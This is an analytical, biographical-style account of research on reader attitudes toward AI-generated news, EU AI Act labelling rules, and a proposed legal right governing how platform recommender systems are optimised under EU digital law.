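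Of all participants, 60.3% said they would feel manipulated if they read AI-written news without being told, and 21.5% disagreed. But the label they saw made no significant difference to whether they would share or pay for the article, or to how misleading they thought its source was. It affected trust only in the immigration story, which people trusted less when the label named AI.

The 60.3% figure is good evidence that many people object in principle to undisclosed AI news. The authors also use it to argue against the exemption for edited text, but it is weaker evidence for that, because the question did not mention an editor. Someone who would feel manipulated by a fully automated article might not mind one that a journalist had checked.

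The authors also conclude that readers want more control, above all to filter news by source, report articles and complain. They treat 3 as the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7, but the midpoint is 4, and the average for each of the seven options was below 4. A sizeable minority did want some of these options, and 38.1% wanted to be able to complain to the news organisation. The authors' main policy argument, which does not depend on those averages, is that a label tells readers that AI produced a text, but not whether the text is reliable or what they can do about it. They asked the Commission to decide what Article 50 is for before writing guidance on it.

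### Resistance to AI in the news

In July and August 2023, the Lab had already surveyed a larger group, just under 1,500 Dutch adults, online about how they might resist AI in journalism. Morosoli, Resendez, Naudts, Helberger and de Vreese (2025) reported the results in *“I Resist”. A Study of Individual Attitudes Towards Generative AI in Journalism*. They measured resistance with five statements, for example that the respondent would not pay for AI-produced news, or would stop reading a newspaper that used AI to write its articles. The average was 4.42, slightly on the resistant side of a scale from 1 to 7.

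People who saw more benefits in AI for journalism trusted it much more. Each extra point on the benefits scale went with 0.74 points more trust. The link also held in the other direction, so the survey cannot show whether seeing benefits creates trust or the reverse.

Distrust had a much weaker link with resistance. Someone who trusted AI one point less scored only 0.14 points higher on resistance. Even with age, gender, education and other forms of trust included, the model explained only about 2% of the differences in resistance between people. The paper first states that distrust can turn into action, but its closing paragraph states that distrust does not seem to lead to active resistance. The study measured what people said they would do and did not track whether they actually cancelled subscriptions.

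The authors also report that people who see more benefits find AI-written news more credible, but the two statements used to measure credibility are about articles by a human alone and by a human working with AI.

The authors use the survey to criticise the AI Act for giving readers few rights they can act on, and suggest that the ways people want to resist could help lawmakers design such rights. This is a sensible use of the findings, because it only requires that many people would like to avoid AI news, whatever their reasons.

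### Three conversations with citizens

To learn people's reasons, the Lab turned to focus groups. *Public accountability and regulatory expectations for AI in journalism* (Morosoli, Naudts and colleagues, 2025) reports on three groups of seven Dutch citizens, aged 24 to 63, held in the summer of 2024. Participants wrote down their three main worries about AI-generated content and ranked them as a group. They then looked at news items they knew were AI-generated and discussed what they would want to know and what rights they should have. Morosoli and Naudts collected the data, and their co-authors were Hannes Cools, Karthikeya Venkatraj, Helberger and de Vreese. The article is in the journal's 2026 volume.

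Participants wanted the same binding rules for every news organisation. Several wanted to see the sources behind an article, and some suggested an official seal showing that a publisher had followed the rules. But one pointed out that fake logos already mislead people, and others asked who would enforce such a system. Participants mostly blamed the person or organisation using the AI if something went wrong, and one wondered about fines.

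Current law offers them little of this. Anyone can complain to a supervisory authority about a breach of the AI Act, but a reader would first have to discover that an unlabelled article was generated by AI. The Act's right to an explanation covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and systems used to produce news are not normally classed as high-risk.

The groups also wanted a human to check AI-generated news before publication. Article 50(4) lifts the duty to label on a similar condition. By meeting this demand, a newspaper can therefore avoid another of the participants' demands, that readers should know when AI wrote something. The authors add that an editor who signs off on AI output may take the blame for errors they had little power to prevent.

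Three groups can show which concerns people have and how they argue about them, but not how common those concerns are in the Netherlands. The sessions also began with worries, which may have made participants keener on regulation. The article's claim that participants strongly preferred a say in making the rules has little support in the published remarks, which are mostly about what the rules should contain and who should enforce them.

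### The case against labels

Labels can also do harm. In two University of Zurich experiments with nearly 2,000 participants, people found headlines labeled "AI-generated" less credible and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. Participants assumed that AI had written the whole article, according to The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as "AI-generated"*. A newspaper that used AI for a small part of an article could therefore lose as much trust as one that used it to write the whole article.

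This gives newsrooms a reason to use the exemption and say nothing. Piasecki and colleagues knew of the Zurich results but still advised publishers to disclose, because readers who found out later might feel manipulated and trust the publishers even less. Their survey supports that fear, but they did not test what happens when readers find out.

ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* reports Lin and Zhang's finding that labels lowered trust in accurate posts about science and raised it in false ones. Participants with very negative views of AI marked down the accurate posts even more, and for one of the two subjects they still found false posts more credible with a label. If this also holds for news, a bare label could make readers worse at telling true stories from false ones. But social media posts about science differ from newspaper articles, and Morosoli,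 van der Goot and colleagues note that the evidence on news is mixed.

All these experiments tested short labels that name AI as the source. The focus groups wanted more detail, such as which sources an article used and whether a person had checked it. A label like that might avoid some of the harm, because readers would not have to guess how much of the work AI had done, but it would take longer to read. The EU AI Office's working group on disclosure faced the same trade-off when it asked how to make labels meaningful without overwhelming people. *Understanding AI transparency* (Helberger, Miotto and Cools, 2026) set out the research on labels for the group in March 2026.

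## Recommender systems, advisory work and present position, 2024 to 2026

Recommender systems largely determine which articles and videos reach people on large platforms, and labels on AI-written news do not affect that selection. The companies that own these systems choose what they optimize for. Naudts studied this choice with Helberger, Michael Veale and Marijn Sax. Veale was then an associate professor of law at University College London, and Sax, an assistant professor at IViR, has a background in law, philosophy and political science.

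The four argue for a "right to constructive optimization", meaning roughly that a recommender system should serve its users and society as well as the company that runs it. They first proposed it in *Toward Constructive Optimisation* (2024), a chapter in *Digital Fairness for Consumers*, a volume of independent research that the European consumer organisation BEUC commissioned. The same year, they and four others published draft legal text for the right in *Towards Digital Fairness* (Micklitz, Helberger and colleagues, 2024). *A Right to Constructive Optimization* followed in the *Journal of Consumer Policy* in March 2025.

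### What a feed aims for

For each user and video, the software behind a typical video feed estimates things such as how long the person will watch, combines the estimates into a score, and puts the highest-scoring videos at the top. Someone at the company has to decide which estimates count and how much.

Suppose a woman starts watching cooking videos because she wants to eat better. The software predicts that she would watch a crash diet video for eight minutes and a recipe video for five. It estimates a 20% chance that she would later call the diet video worth her time, and an 80% chance for the recipe. If the company ranks by minutes alone, the diet video comes first. If it adds ten times that probability to the minutes, the recipe comes first, with 13 points to the diet video's 10.

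Naudts and his co-authors object to companies that use the promise of personalization to hide "self-serving optimization". They instead take their standard from Iris Marion Young's ideas of self-development and self-determination, which Naudts had already used in his work on oppression. In the draft, they argue that recommender systems should help people explore their own preferences and communicate in settings where others hear them, and that people should be able to contest the system's goals.

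The 2025 article argues that the largest platforms, though private companies, owe people this because they perform a public function. Helberger, Micklitz and Twigg-Flesner (2025), summarising the argument in *Escher's Relativity*, describe these platforms as providers of the public information infrastructure. People therefore have a claim against them as democratic citizens as well as consumers. The article adds four conditions from Young: inclusivity, political equality, reasonableness and publicity. Roughly, everyone affected should have an equal part in the discussion, be willing to listen, and give reasons that others can follow.

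This argument is much stronger for a site where millions of people get their news than for an online shop that recommends clothes. The 2024 draft covered both, along with job sites and entertainment. The 2025 article concentrates on the largest platforms.

### The feed under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act is the EU's 2022 regulation on online platforms, and its strictest rules apply to those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. If the video platform is that large, it has several duties towards the woman watching cooking videos.

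Under Article 27, the platform must explain the "main parameters" of its feed in plain language in its terms and conditions. She can read there that the ranking depends on her viewing history and on how long she is likely to watch. Article 38 also requires the platform to offer at least one version of the feed that does not rely on profiling, which here means using her personal data to predict what she will watch. Smaller platforms do not have to offer such a version, according to Reviglio and Fabbri in *Navigating the Digital Services Act*.

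The switch between feeds must be easy to reach, and Article 25 forbids manipulative interface design. In March 2026 EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, filed a complaint accusing YouTube of breaking these rules by making the unprofiled option "counter-intuitive and difficult to access". EDRi also wanted YouTube to stop nudging users back to the company's preferred settings. These are one side's allegations. Even a perfect switch would be of limited help to the woman, because an unprofiled feed might rank videos by popularity and still show her crash diet videos, since they are popular.

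Articles 34 and 35 look more promising. The largest platforms must assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, including risks to fundamental rights and public health from the design of their recommender systems, and then reduce them. But according to the policy brief *Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026), platforms have rarely dealt with such design risks in a meaningful way after three rounds of assessments. They tend to write about "bad actors" who post illegal material. The problem with the diet videos is how the platform ranks them, since the videos may be legal and the people who made them may mean well.

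The woman can also do little herself. Helberger and colleagues observe that consumers have hardly any direct rights against platforms under the EU's newer digital laws, and mostly have to complain to an authority. The Digital Services Act lets users seek compensation for damage caused by a breach, but she would have to prove both without access to the company's data.

### The feed under the proposed right

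The draft right would change how regulators and courts read the existing rules. "Main parameters" in Article 27 would mean the economic or social goals of the system. The platform would have to disclose that it ranks for viewing time and explain how it took users' interests into account when it trained the model. It would also have to describe the expertise of the staff involved and what management had done to steer the system towards those interests.

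The risk assessment would cover much more than software. *Toward Constructive Optimisation* treats a recommender system as a "stack" of layers, from the app's interface and the ranking engine to the data, the business targets and the management. The stack even includes hiring practices and performance reviews. If the manager of the feed earns a bonus for total viewing time, a regulator should look at the bonus as well as the code. This is the most useful idea in the proposal, because a regulator who tested only the ranking engine might find that it worked exactly as its makers intended, but not learn why they wanted it to work that way.

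The platform would also have to show that it had actively involved the people affected, who in this case might include people who have had eating disorders. If it could not, the regulator could presume a systemic risk. Because companies change their feeds constantly, the paper proposes periodic monitoring rather than a single inspection.

Consumer law would add a further check, because the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans practices that fall short of "professional diligence" and are likely to distort consumers' economic behaviour. Under the draft, a company fails the diligence test if it designs a recommender system "solely" for measures that serve its own interests.

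The word "solely" sets a weak standard. The platform could add one times the probability that the woman would find a video worthwhile, instead of ten times. The diet video would still win, by 8.2 points to 5.8, but the company could argue that it no longer ranked videos only for its own benefit.

### Who could claim the right

Under the draft's first article, companies "must" organise their recommender systems in a way that takes account of the legitimate interests of users and social groups, including marginalised people. But Micklitz and colleagues, who modelled the article on one in the proposed European Media Freedom Act, describe it as "less of an enforceable right and more of a legitimate expectation". Nobody could bring a court case based on it alone. They intended it to influence how courts and regulators interpret other laws, because they thought it unrealistic at that point to amend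 the Digital Services Act.

For the largest platforms, the European Commission would be the main enforcer, since it already supervises their duties on systemic risk. Consumers and their organisations would have to rely on the law on unfair practices, and the same set of proposals would make that easier. Peter Rott, a German law professor, wrote the underlying study on the burden of proof. The procedure would have three steps:

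- The claimant presents enough facts to make an unfair practice plausible.
- The court orders the company to give a meaningful explanation and, where necessary, to disclose evidence.
- If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the practice was unfair.

The court would also presume that the practice caused the harm if that kind of harm typically follows from it. The woman could start with recordings of her feed, and the company would then have to explain the ranking. This would help her more than a new reading of "main parameters", because the company holds the evidence she needs.

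However, legislators would have to amend the directive to give her these advantages. The directive also focuses on economic behaviour, so she might have a case if the feed led her to buy a diet plan, but probably not if it only made her miserable. The group therefore proposed a new test of whether a digital practice distorts a consumer's "autonomous decision-making" in a way that causes or is likely to cause harm.

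### Vagueness, cost and the public interest

The draft is vague. Its recitals protect people's "true considered interests" and its first article protects their "legitimate interests", but it defines neither term. The paper also criticises EU digital law for using fundamental rights as a "generic, catch-all placeholder", yet the draft's first article relies on a list of fundamental rights.

The authors answer that Young's two values determine the content of the right, and that companies would have to publish their design choices so that outsiders can judge them. This works for the clearest cases, such as when a platform consulted nobody. But a judge would struggle to say whether the weight on worthwhile videos should be ten or four.

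CIPL (2025), a think tank that receives funding from the law firm Hunton and more than 85 companies, raises an objection that touches on cost. It was responding to the EU's plans for a Digital Fairness Act in general, not to this right, and wanted new legislation only as a last resort, through narrow amendments to existing laws. A right that works through existing laws partly meets that demand, although documenting and monitoring every layer of a recommender system would still be expensive.

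The authors concede that the stack approach can be "overwhelming" and can produce a fragmented analysis, but call its complexity "a feature, not a bug", because one can examine each layer separately or look at how the layers interact. This helps a regulator decide where to start, but it does not make compliance cheaper. The 2025 article's focus on the largest platforms does more to keep the burden off small firms.

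The objection that somebody has to define the public interest is harder to answer. The draft would leave much of this to participation, especially by historically disadvantaged groups, and would let people contest a system's goals. Naudts had recommended much the same in his paper on oppression, but neither paper has a rule for settling disagreements between participants. Someone recovering from an eating disorder may want every diet video removed, while someone with diabetes may depend on advice about losing weight. The platform would also choose whom to invite.

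In practice the Commission would often make the final decision about the largest platforms, and its priorities change. Helberger and colleagues describe its recent shift from consumer protection towards competition and innovation. They counted 62 uses of "innovation" and one of "consumer" in its AI Continent Action Plan. Different Commissions could interpret a standard as open as this one very differently.

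### From the right to a Digital Fairness Act

The BEUC report's researchers hoped their proposals would become the foundation of a Digital Fairness Act. At the end of 2025, the European Commission planned to propose such an act by the end of 2026, according to its *Public consultation on the Digital Fairness Act* (2025).

Supporters of stricter rules disagree about how much requires a new act. In *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, Szymielewicz (2026), who works for the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon, looks at how regulators could use the existing Digital Services Act to push platforms towards better algorithms. Her approach is close to that of the 2024 draft, which also tries to get more out of existing law. Albert and colleagues think the existing framework cannot fully close the gap. The poor risk assessments support them to some extent, but weak enforcement of a good rule could also have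 led to poor assessments.

Their brief calls for a ban on "hostile and unfair design", a stricter standard of professional diligence for digital services, and a reversed burden of proof. It includes as supporting documents the 2024 journal article and the BEUC report, both of which Naudts co-wrote, but does not mention a right to constructive optimization. The right is also absent from the main demands in BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which include action against addictive design and unfair personalisation. The campaign has taken up the practical tools from the 2024 proposals more readily than the right itself.

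### Conferences, advisory roles and present post

Naudts presented the right at a communication conference in Ljubljana in September 2024, according to the University of Amsterdam. The following month he helped organise the European edition of the Privacy Law Scholars Conference in Amsterdam, with Sax, Ausloos and others. He also spoke that year at events on AI in education in Leuven and on gender and AI in Brussels.

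On 24 June 2025 he ran a session called "The hidden costs of digital sovereignty" with C. Papaevangelou and P. Vogiatzoglou at the ACM fairness conference in Athens. It covered Greece's data infrastructures as a "site of political contestation". Digital sovereignty usually means a state's control over its own data and technology. The subject fits Naudts's long-standing interest in who makes decisions about technology and who benefits from them.

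The same university profile lists an advisory role with the Council of Europe and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit organisation, but gives no dates or tasks. Raphaële Xenidis, who co-wrote the papers on fairness metrics, wrote the Council's December 2025 report on legal protection, part of its work on AI and equality.

In early 2026 Naudts still held his postdoctoral position in Amsterdam and his affiliation with CiTiP. In May 2026 the University of Amsterdam listed him, without a job title, in the information law section of its law faculty.
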